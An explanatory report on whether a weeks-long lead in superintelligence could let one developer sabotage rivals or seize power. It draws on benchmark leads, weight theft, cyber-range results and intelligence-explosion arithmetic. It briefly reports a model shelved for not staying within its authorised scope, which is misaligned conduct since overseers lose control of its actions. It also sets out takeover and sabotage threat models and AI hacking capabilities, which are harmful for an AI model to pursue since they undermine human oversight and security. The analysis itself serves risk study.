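# Whether a short lead in superintelligence could let one developer sabotage or dominate its rivals, and what this means for the concentration of power

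## What is the claim, and where does it come from?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it yet, but several companies are trying to, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some researchers and company heads argue that the first to succeed could use a lead of months, or even weeks, to disable its competitors, outgrow them economically or overpower governments. Critics reply that leads in AI are short, that capabilities spread, and that factories, armies and legal systems change more slowly than software. If the critics are wrong, a single company, government or person could become able to act without needing anyone's consent or fearing anyone's resistance, which writers on the subject call concentration of power.

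### Basic terms

Definitions of superintelligence vary. CBS News' September 2026 explainer, *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, gives two versions. A petition from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, describes AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Max Tegmark, an AI researcher at MIT, gave CBS an example that goes well beyond that definition, an AI or a massive cluster of AIs smarter than all eight billion people together. The difference matters because a program somewhat better than the best human hacker gives its owner much less power than one that can outthink every security service at once.

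A developer is an organisation that trains frontier models, the most capable AI models at the time. Its lead is how much sooner it reaches a given capability than the next developer, measured in calendar time. Any company or state behind the leader is a follower. The capability gap is the difference in ability between leader and follower at one moment, and the same lead can mean a small gap or a large one. For example, if some measured ability of AI models doubles every year, a developer with a two-month lead has a model about 12 per cent better than the follower's, but if the ability doubles every month, the leader's model is four times as good.

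Compute means the computing hardware, and the running time on it, that developers use to train and operate models. Training produces model weights, a file of learned numbers, and anyone with a copy of that file and enough compute can run the model. A rival that steals the weights can therefore eliminate a developer's lead immediately. An intelligence explosion is a period of rapid, self-reinforcing progress that begins once AI does most AI research, with better models finding better methods, which in turn yield even better models.

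### The five premises

Reduced to its parts, the argument runs as follows.

1. One developer reaches superintelligence first.
2. Its rivals are weeks or months behind.
3. The capability gap in that time is, or becomes, very large.
4. The leader can turn the gap into sabotage or dominance before its rivals catch up or a state intervenes.
5. Whoever directs the leader's systems then holds power that nobody can check.

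Premise 2 specifies a short lead because that fits the industry. The researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, puts Anthropic, OpenAI and Google within a few months of one another. The shortness of the lead does nothing to support the conclusion, since a developer ten years ahead would find every later step easier. With so little time available, the argument depends almost entirely on the claim that the gap becomes very large, and the usual reason for believing that is an expected intelligence explosion.

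A large gap does not by itself give anyone power over others. KatjaGrace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a reading-group guide to a chapter of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, points out that AI could become more productive than all of humanity without giving anybody a strategic advantage, because different parties might control different copies. Control of most technologies is spread in this way. The leader might sell access to its best model, as companies normally do. KatjaGrace doubts that developers will find it hard to choose between selling and hoarding, and expects one option to look obviously better when the time comes. She also cautions anyone tempted to hoard that a lone inventor of writing could have mistaken it for a good tool of conquest, and would probably have done better to share it.

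Premise 4 thus assumes that the leader holds back its strongest system, or at least keeps the use that matters to itself. It also needs an explanation of why the followers could not defend themselves. Cotra argues that defenders will increasingly need AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. They will need it to find flaws in software before attackers do, to detect fraud at machine speed and to stop hostile drones. She expects every country's military eventually to depend wholly on AI for protection against other countries' AI-run forces. A follower with weaker AI would then have weaker defences too, however many soldiers it employed. The argument has less force in a world that has only begun to hand its defences over to AI, because guarded buildings, paper records and human soldiers still count for a good deal there.

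Premise 5 assumes that the systems obey. If they are misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developer did not intend, the leader could outpace and disable every rival and still end up with no power of its own. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued in a post quoted by CBS News that the companies cannot control even their current models. He added that successful control would also be alarming, because it would leave a tiny handful of people in command of a population of superintelligences. KatjaGrace's guide points out that the group that builds a system and the group that controls it can differ greatly in size. Thousands of employees may work on a model that a few executives direct.

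### Four outcomes that "winning" can mean

People who talk about winning the AI race, or about dominance, may mean any of four outcomes, which differ greatly in what the leader has to achieve.

| Outcome | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Winning a market | A better or cheaper product. None of the five premises has to hold in full. |
| Slowing a rival | The sabotage part of premise 4, against one target and for a limited time. A modest edge in hacking may be enough. |
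| Permanently stopping all rivals | Premises 1, 3 and 4, against every follower, including states and projects that do not exist yet. |
| Ruling a country or the world | Premises 1, 3, 4 and 5 when a developer starts from its lead in AI. A sitting head of government may need much less. |

Premise 2 appears nowhere in the table because it only fixes how much time the leader has.

A company can win a market even when its rivals' models are nearly as good. Brand, price and distribution often decide who wins, and the losers stay in business and compete again with their next model. The winner's revenue may pay for more compute, but a large market share doesn't change the power of courts, regulators and armies.

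A state or developer does not need to be ahead to slow a rival. A state with no frontier developer of its own could delay a leading one with a cyberattack or, at the extreme, missile strikes on data centres. Delay matters to the argument because it can widen a lead. A developer that is two months ahead and sets its follower back by three months is then five months ahead, and if progress is fast, those three months could matter more than the original two. Limited sabotage could therefore help produce the very large gap that the other premises require.

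Stopping all rivals for good is a much bigger task, and opinion is divided on whether any technological lead would be enough. RAND, an American research organisation, describes two camps. One expects rivals to invest, imitate and shift resources until early advantages wear away, as economists have seen with earlier technologies. The other thinks advanced AI might let a leader entrench its position permanently. RAND calls this a decisive economic advantage when the contest is economic. A leader in that position would not need to govern anybody. It could prevent other organisations from building superintelligence and otherwise leave parliaments and police forces alone.

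Ruling people is harder still. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, points to Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was much stronger by every measure but still failed to install or keep the government it wanted. But someone could seize one country without stopping any AI project abroad, so rule does not always come after victory over rivals. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, a post for the research group Forethought, nonplus (2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23 per cent. Most of that risk involves a head of government. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8 per cent, mainly because a company has to get past its own government, which can see it growing too powerful and has the means to stop it. These numbers combine gut estimates with a simple model and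 are best read as a ranking of routes. They assume that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend.

### Where the argument comes from

The oldest part of the claim is the idea behind the very large gap. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1966, though most later writers date it to 1965) opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Irving John Good was a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime code-breaking. In a passage reproduced in the *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such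 a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good was comparing machines with humans, and the passage doesn't mention a second developer racing the first.

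Nick Bostrom introduced rival builders to the argument. In *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005), a note published in a philosophy journal in 2006, he defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, or even a moral code that everyone enforced on everyone else. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton of some kind. He wrote that one could arise from a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology, because an agency with a decisive lead could use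 its superiority to keep others from catching up, especially in the fields on which its security depended. This is an early version of premise 4, though Bostrom doesn't specify how long the lead would be.

Chapter 5 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for the position of a project whose technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". According to Katja Grace's summary, the chapter separates the question of whether a project will gain such an advantage from the question of whether it will then use it to form a singleton. The first depends on how the project's lead compares with the length of the takeoff, which is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. On the second, Bostrom thought a superintelligence would be more likely to use the advantage than a human group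 would. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the notion is relative to circumstances, since a technology sufficient for world domination in the year 1000 might not suffice today. By the same reasoning, a leader has to outclass whatever AI its followers have developed by the time it acts.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, objected almost at once. In a dissenting passage he contributed to KatjaGrace's guide, he argued that small groups with a new technology normally lose their advantage to the much larger world around them. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else, and he noted in the discussion below that even this would give it only a modest fraction of world output. One reader replied that a project need not outproduce the world if it can overpower armies or steal what others make.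 Christiano answered that theft works only for someone better at theft than the rest of the world, and that AI looked more suited to production than to war. He did grant that if capability changed very fast, especially if this surprised most of the world, it would lead to a decisive strategic advantage. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued from historical cases that a gradual takeoff could be enough. He later added a note that the original argument "made a big mistake".

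In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, applied the argument to states. His essay series Situational Awareness claims that every month of lead will matter for safety, because democracies could slow down and test their systems if they were two years ahead of China, but not if they were only two months ahead. When he discussed power, he mostly wrote about leads of years. He argued that a lead of one to three years could bring a victory as lopsided as the American-led coalition's over Iraq in 1991, when a technological edge of 20 to 30 years decided the ground war in 100 hours. He called it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" if there is a rapid intelligence explosion, because months could then separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. He suggested that the first superhuman systems might be all the leader needs, if their hacking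 could shut down militaries without such systems.

Mateusz credits Aschenbrenner's essays and *Machines of Loving Grace*, by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, with bringing this race argument to prominence. He distinguishes several claims within it. The first is that some AI system could in principle give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage. A stronger claim is that the United States could build such a system soon enough to justify the investment. Two further questions are whether American supremacy would be good and whether racing would still be the best policy once China reacted. He thinks advocates usually argue for the race and leave the rest as background assumptions. The same distinctions matter when the leader is a company, which has no army or territory of its own and works under a government that can tax, regulate or seize it.

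The question became practical in 2026 because the conditions the argument assumes began to seem close. According to Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate*, Amodei wrote in September that AI development had accelerated sharply, partly because AI increasingly helps to build its own successors. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, now expects much faster gains within a year or two for the same reason. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* rejects a race that leaves one company as "the sole winner".

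## How far ahead is the leading developer today?

On public tests, the leading developer is usually between a few weeks and a few months ahead of its nearest rival. The best models that anyone can download trail the leader by roughly four to seven months. These figures cover only models that developers have released or lent to outside testers. The argument about dominance concerns a model that the leader keeps to itself, and nobody has publicly measured that kind of lead.

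### The nearest rival

The best record of which developer has led, and for how long, comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines more than 50 benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, into a single score. The scale is arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. When the index launched, a model that scored five points higher could handle tasks roughly twice as long, measured by the time a skilled person would need.

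OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and 16 more models had taken the lead by June 2026. These 17 models held first place for a median of about seven weeks, and none held it for 100 days.

A company can lead for much longer than any one of its models, because developers often overtake their own models. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and its o1 for the next 98, so the company led for 194 days straight. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's data, counts 12 changes of leading company since GPT-4, or about one every three months since early 2024. Some of those changes may be noise, because Epoch AI treats any increase in the estimated score as a change of leader. It notes that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases.

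The top spot has kept changing since June. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on its release in September 2026, two points more than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. By 23 October, Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 were tied for first at 169, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI recalculates the index as results come in, which is probably why Astra's score had risen. Less than three weeks later, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174. If the old conversion from index points to task length still holds, Fable 5.2 can handle tasks about twice as long as the October leaders could, so a lead of weeks can already come with a noticeable gap in ability.

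The lead changed even faster on a separate index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026). Google claimed first place there for Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October, according to PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices*. *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, also from PYMNTS, reports that about two weeks later Fable 5.2 had passed Gemini by 65 points to 59.

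The ranking also depends on which skill is measured. Lee found that Astra set a record in mathematics in September but trailed Fable 5.1 by three points in software engineering. A developer that wanted to sabotage its rivals would care most about hacking, and one that hoped to speed up its own research would care about programming and experiment design, but ranking first overall is weak evidence of a lead in either area.

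### Open models, China and Europe

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Once such a model matches one of the leader's capabilities, that capability is available even to followers that could never have trained a frontier model.

For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI measured how long it had been since the best model in the world was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average lag was four months, and the average gap was eight points. The lag grows to six months if the open model's estimated score has to be higher outright. An earlier comparison, with data to October 2025, found a lag of three months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year.

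In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published its first estimate of how far leading open-weight models trail the frontier at hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. The seven-month figure comes from long simulated attacks on whole networks, which AISI has fewer of and regards as weaker evidence.

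AISI also cautioned that open models might not repeat the large jumps that two closed models had made in April. Three months later, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry, found a lag at the upper end of AISI's range, though with different tests. CAISI, AISI's counterpart in the American government, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for hacking at its release, but that it was still significantly less capable than the best closed American models.

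A test by the evaluation company Vals points to a smaller gap. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, citing WIRED, reports that a restricted OpenAI model reached about 81 per cent of the objectives across two simulated networks, and a downloadable DeepSeek model reached 73 per cent. In the harder scenario, which required moving from one company's network into another's, the OpenAI model reached 27 of 31 objectives and the DeepSeek model reached 21. Open models seem to fall furthest behind on long chains of actions, which a serious campaign of sabotage would require.

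Every model that has led the index since 2023 comes from the United States. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025), which draws on literature up to November 2025, puts European companies 6 to 12 months behind. A leading American company that hoped to dominate would be a few weeks ahead of its domestic competitors and perhaps half a year ahead of Chinese ones, so other American companies are the most likely to catch up in time.

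### What public scores miss

Developers normally use a new model inside the company before they release it, which researchers call internal deployment. In October 2026 OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, 2026). OpenAI had used the same model for a claim it made a month earlier about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. It warned that results without a machine-checked proof could contain errors. Even so, the company had been using a strong mathematical model for at least a month while public rankings could only include its older ones.

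GPT-6.1 Astra was missing from the rankings because OpenAI had shelved its planned October release. It did so because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Anyone who judged OpenAI by its public models that month was therefore judging it by GPT-6 Astra, released in September.

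Neither case proves that OpenAI was further ahead than it seemed. Anthropic and Google may have unreleased models too, and the leader's real lead is longer than it looks only if the leader has made more unreleased progress than the follower.

Release dates alone can give a distorted measure of a short lead. Mantell and Stewart note that Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners on 30 September and to the public on 13 October. A typical lead is seven weeks, so which of those dates a ranking uses makes a real difference.

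Public tests can also make followers look closer to the leader than they are, because developers can tune their models to do well on them. Epoch AI sees some evidence that open-weight developers do this more aggressively. If so, the true gap is larger than the index suggests. When Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index in October 2026 so that 60 per cent of it used private tests or hidden answers, the gap between the best closed and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. Tuning may not explain the whole change, since the company replaced several tests at the same time.

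Benchmarks also cannot show which of two models is better when both score close to 100 per cent. This happened in December 2026 with Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI built with stronger defences than its earlier ones. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra both broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. But GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, a difference that would matter to an attacker with little time. The results also don't show how far behind GPT-5.6 Sol is, because it may have nearly succeeded or made no progress.

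A benchmark score measures what a model can do with limited compute, and developers have very unequal amounts of compute. Bogaart and colleagues report that about 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10 per cent to China. A Chinese developer that matches an American score seven months later may therefore have to run far fewer copies of its model, or run them for less time. The same holds between companies, though national totals do not show how much compute each company controls.

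### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

The Last Ones, one of AISI's simulated attacks, takes 32 steps to work through a corporate network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also finished it by May, so Anthropic's lead on this test lasted only weeks.

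GPT-5.5 had ended Anthropic's lead on one milestone, but Anthropic still had the better hacking model on other measures. Epoch AI placed Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend on its index of hacking tests. Rivals can also beat the trend, so Anthropic's lead over them may be shorter than seven months. On the same index, Mythos Preview scored 165 and GPT-5.5 scored 162, according to Mantell and Stewart. The difference was wider on ExploitBench, a CAISI test, where Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7, according to a social-media post that Mediafax reproduces.

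Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in their software before the model's public release. The post reproduced by Mediafax lists Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and Google among these organisations. Google is one of Anthropic's closest competitors, so Anthropic used part of its lead to strengthen a rival's defences.

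The effect shows up in public records of software flaws. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 large organisations disclosed around 1,500 flaws of high or critical severity in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record from before Mythos Preview. Other AI models may have found some of these flaws.

A study summarised in the same post tried to estimate the programme's effect by comparing 13 companies with access to 267 Chinese technology companies without it. The 13 disclosed about 120 per cent more flaws than the Chinese companies, but only about 40 per cent more than a second comparison group of 26 large companies outside China. The smaller figure is probably the better estimate because the large companies are more like the participants. Even that comparison is imperfect, because Anthropic chose the participants and the number of disclosed flaws does not measure how many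 attacks the repairs prevented.

Repairs also take time to reach users, and a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Bogaart and colleagues report that in a controlled test by Epoch AI, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six versions before users had received the update, at a cost of about $1,000 each. A few weeks of restricted access therefore help most when software makers can deliver updates quickly.

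The Mythos Preview case shows that one developer can briefly be the only one with a dangerous capability, and that even a few weeks' lead can be useful. A hostile leader could have kept the flaws its model found secret and saved them for breaking into other people's systems. The damage it could have done is unknown, because Anthropic did not try and AISI's simulated network had no active defenders. Mythos Preview was also far from superintelligent, so the case is weak evidence about what a much more capable model could do in the same time.

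### How followers catch up

Rivals sometimes catch up without copying the leader. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, the same month in which Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so OpenAI must have done most of the work before it could have learned much from Anthropic. Tighter secrecy at Anthropic would have made little difference. When followers do learn from the leader, the knowledge spreads in four main ways, which economists collectively call diffusion.

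**Hiring.** Researchers who change jobs bring knowledge of which methods worked and which failed. Developers can slow this spread by paying well or by dividing projects so that few employees know the whole design. Hiring from the leader matters less once a follower can train its own experts. An analysis cited by the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the American military academy West Point, found that almost half of the roughly 200 authors behind DeepSeek's R1 model had studied only in China. If AI systems come to do most of the research, hiring could spread even less knowledge, because fewer people would know the leader's methods.

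Many of the ideas used in current models appeared in open papers, including the transformer, the network design behind most language models. The Modern War Institute argues that such ideas now spread within months or even weeks, so advantage depends on compute, skilled staff and the speed of adoption. Its examples are mostly methods that their inventors chose to publish or models whose weights became public. A leader that stopped publishing would lose some credit and become less attractive to researchers who want to publish, but nothing would force it to share its methods if it expected a decisive advantage from keeping them secret.

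In distillation, a follower sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. This is a cheap way to imitate abilities that the leader may have spent heavily to develop, but it requires access to the leader's model. The leader can block suspicious accounts, limit the number of questions and hide the model's intermediate reasoning. It can prevent distillation almost completely by keeping the model internal, but it then loses revenue that would have paid for more compute. The leader can also compromise by giving only trusted partners access, as with Mythos Preview, so that would-be imitators have far fewer chances to question the model.

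**Theft of weights** is the quickest way for a rival to catch up, because the thief gets a finished model. After the weights of Meta's LLaMA leaked in March 2023, outside programmers produced improved and adapted versions within weeks, according to the Modern War Institute. Developers can guard against theft by keeping the weights on isolated machines, giving very few employees access and limiting how much data can leave the building.

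Better hacking models will test those defences. In the Zero Energy exercise, AI models attacked the research section of a fictional company. But the models' safeguards were off, nobody was watching the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. A senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, according to Help Net Security.

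A stolen model also loses value as the leader improves its own. If models improve slowly, a theft can wipe out the lead for months. If they improve very quickly, the stolen copy may be out of date within weeks, unless the thief can use it to do AI research at a similar pace.

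## Can a lead of weeks become a large gap in capability?

A lead of a few weeks produces a large capability gap only if the leader improves many times faster than developers do today. Even then, the follower reaches the same level a few weeks later unless something besides its late start slows it down. The dispute is therefore about how much AI progress will speed up once AI does the research, and how much of that speedup the leader can keep from its rivals.

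Bostrom compared the length of the takeoff to superintelligence with the usual lag between competing projects. If the takeoff is shorter than the lag, the leader can finish before anyone else has started, and a single leader is likely. If it is much longer, several projects go through it at the same time, each with rivals that are nearly as capable at every stage. Models on Epoch AI's index have held first place for a median of seven weeks, so by this comparison a takeoff would have to take less than about seven weeks for a typical leader to finish before its rivals start.

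Bostrom's case for a quick takeoff treats the speed at which a system improves as the effort going into improving it (optimisation power) divided by its resistance to improvement (recalcitrance). *Superintelligence 6*, an earlier guide from the reading group that discussed his book, describes a crossover point after which much of the effort comes from the AI itself, so each improvement adds to the effort going into the next. Bostrom also expected recalcitrance to fall, and concluded that a fast or medium takeoff was likely, though he could not exclude a slow one. *Superintelligence 6* calls this one of the most controversial arguments in the book and disagrees with it. Even if the argument holds, a medium takeoff in Bostrom's sense lasts months or years, which is longer than the leads that developers have today.

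### The arithmetic of leads and gaps

Suppose that the follower repeats the leader's path L weeks later. Its score today is then whatever the leader's score was L weeks ago, and the capability gap is the progress that the leader made in the last L weeks. When progress is steady, this comes to

gap = pace × lead.

AI models have recently gained about 15 points a year on Epoch AI's index. At that pace, a seven-week lead equals 15 × 7/52, or about 2 points. At ten times that pace, it equals about 20 points, which is the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, released 14 months later. If every five points still doubles the length of the tasks a model can handle, a model 2 points ahead could handle tasks about a third longer, and one 20 points ahead could handle tasks 16 times as long. That conversion is based on much weaker models, so it may not hold near superintelligence.

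The leader is seven weeks ahead in both cases. Faster progress widens the capability gap without giving the leader more time to use it. The table shows what happens if the leader's pace jumps from 15 to 150 points a year, stays there for 13 weeks and then drops back, and the follower's pace changes in the same way seven weeks later.

| Weeks since the leader sped up | Gap in index points |
|---|---|
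| 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 10 |
| 7 | 20 |
| 13 | 20 |
| 16 | 12 |
| 20 | 2 |

The gap stays at its widest for six weeks, then closes because the follower is still advancing quickly after the leader has slowed down. If the leader's progress stopped in week 13, the gap would be zero by week 20. A leader that wanted to turn such a gap into lasting power would have to do so within weeks. If it waited, it would lose the advantage once progress levelled off, whether because the easy discoveries ran out or because a fixed stock of chips could do no more.

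All this assumes that both developers progress at the same speed, but the leader may be faster if it has more compute. If the follower progresses at half the leader's speed, a stretch that takes the leader 13 weeks takes the follower 26, and a seven-week lead grows to 20 weeks. A follower with too few chips might never reach the leader's final level. A small lead grows in calendar time only if the leader has some advantage of this sort in addition to its head start.

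### The software feedback loop

The main reason to expect a tenfold acceleration is that AI may take over AI research. In the Forethought report *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) examine what would happen if AI could do every task in AI research and development (R&D). They hold computing hardware fixed and consider only software, which covers algorithms, training methods, data and the tools that programmers build around a model. New chip factories take years to build, so an intelligence explosion within months would have to come mostly from software.

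Better software speeds up research because it lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or better ones. But researchers make the easy discoveries first, so each further improvement takes more work. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a single AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same hardware can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months for it. If the one after that takes 18, the four AIs then available need four and a half months. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two AIs finish it in a month and a half, which is faster than the first. Progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last, and slows down if it takes more.

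Eth and Davidson express this with a number, r, the returns to software research. It is the number of times software quality doubles each time cumulative research effort (all the work ever done on the problem) doubles. They count software quality as having doubled when an improvement helps AI research as much as running twice as many copies of the same AI would.

The time that each doubling takes follows in three steps. One doubling of software needs 1/r doublings of cumulative effort, so total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new work as the one before. The AI workforce has meanwhile become twice as productive, so the time needed changes by a factor of

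2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

Suppose the first doubling takes 30 days. With r = 1.5, each doubling takes about 0.79 times as long as the one before, so the next three take about 24, 19 and 15 days. With r = 1, every doubling takes 30 days. With r = 0.7, each takes about 1.35 times as long as the one before, so the next four take about 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows in this last case, but software still becomes about 30 times better in a little under a year. Eth and Davidson consider that roughly comparable to the yearly improvement in the best AI systems when they wrote, which included gains from new hardware.

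The formula also gives the gap between two developers. Suppose they have equal compute and share nothing, the follower automates its research 49 days after the leader, and the first doubling takes each of them 30 days. The table shows how many times better the leader's software would be.

| Days since the leader automated research | r = 1.5 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
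| 100 | 9 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| 127 | 50 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| 300 | – | 3.1 | 1.4 |

The last entry for r = 1.5 is blank because the formula predicts infinitely good software after about 145 days. No real system can reach that, so r must fall before then. Until it does, the same seven-week lead produces a growing gap. Below r = 1, the leader is furthest ahead at about the time the follower starts, and its advantage then shrinks. A lead of weeks could therefore be decisive only if r stays above 1 long enough for the gap to become very large.

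Researchers can estimate r from past progress by comparing the rate of software improvement with the growth in research effort. Eth and Davidson rely mainly on work by Epoch AI, which measured effort by the number of published researchers. Epoch AI's central estimate of r for image recognition was 1.4, with a 90 per cent range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates in other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data systems need to learn by trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. A preliminary analysis suggested that r for language models was at least as high as for image recognition.

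Eth and Davidson then adjust their estimate of r upwards for two reasons. Techniques that developers apply after the main training run multiply the gains from better training, which might double r. Measures of efficiency also miss wholly new abilities, which might double it again. Their best guess is that r lies between 1 and 4, though they stress that it could be lower or higher. The adjustments matter because without them the range for image recognition includes both runaway acceleration and progress that dies out. A reader commenting on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a paper that forecasts the size of such an explosion, worried that formal presentation makes such crude estimates look more informative than they are.

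r also can't stay the same forever, because a given set of chips can run only so many programs, and the best of them limits what the chips can do. Eth and Davidson see no reason for that limit to be just above human level. They estimate that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations between birth and adulthood, while the largest AI training runs of early 2025 used close to 10^26. If the estimate for the brain is roughly right, developers could make training at least 100 times more efficient before they matched human learning. They would have to achieve much of that improvement within weeks for a seven-week lead to produce a gap as large as those in the lower rows of the table.

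### Experiments on a fixed stock of chips

Epoch AI's estimates all come from periods when researchers had more computing power every year. The extra chips let researchers run more and larger experiments, and may have produced much of the progress that Epoch AI attributes to the researchers themselves. If so, a million AI researchers with a fixed number of chips would spend most of their time waiting for results, and r would be lower than estimated.

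Eth and Davidson answer that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Researchers can test ideas on small models and extrapolate, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Plentiful AI researchers could also choose experiments more carefully, fix bugs before a run starts and stop a run once the result is clear. They could concentrate on improvements that need little computing power, such as better instructions and tools for existing models. Eth and Davidson also note that efficiency gains shorten training, in response to the objection that each new model takes months to train.

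These workarounds are plausible, but nobody has shown that they would be enough. Eth and Davidson concede that useful experiments may have to grow along with the models, because experiments on a tiny model can reveal little about a vastly more capable one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its R&D compute in 2024 for final training runs, and the rest for experiments and other runs that did not directly produce a public product. It also cites an inconclusive attempt to measure how well labour can replace experimental compute.

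If experiments turn out to limit the pace of AI research, the intelligence explosion is slower and a lead of weeks matters less. But the developer with the most chips can then run the most experiments and advance fastest, so its lead may grow month by month.

### How much the leader discovers by itself

Some writers think that faster progress makes even a modest lead decisive. Kokotajlo based his 2019 version of this argument on military history. Iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he thought that several times in the past 300 years one state could have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier. No state was ever 30 years ahead of its contemporaries. But if the future resembles the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed, as Paul Christiano expected, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be worth as much as a 30-year lead was then.

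Kokotajlo gave two reasons why a company might keep such a lead. Spies and leakers would still be people working inside human institutions, so secrets would not escape 10 or 100 times faster than they do now. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb, and still needed four more years to build its own. A leading project could also manage without selling its discoveries, since investors had supported AI companies such as DeepMind through years of losses. England failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but Kokotajlo thought a whole economy leaks far more than one AI project. He also estimated at least a 30 per cent chance that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, even in a gradual takeoff.

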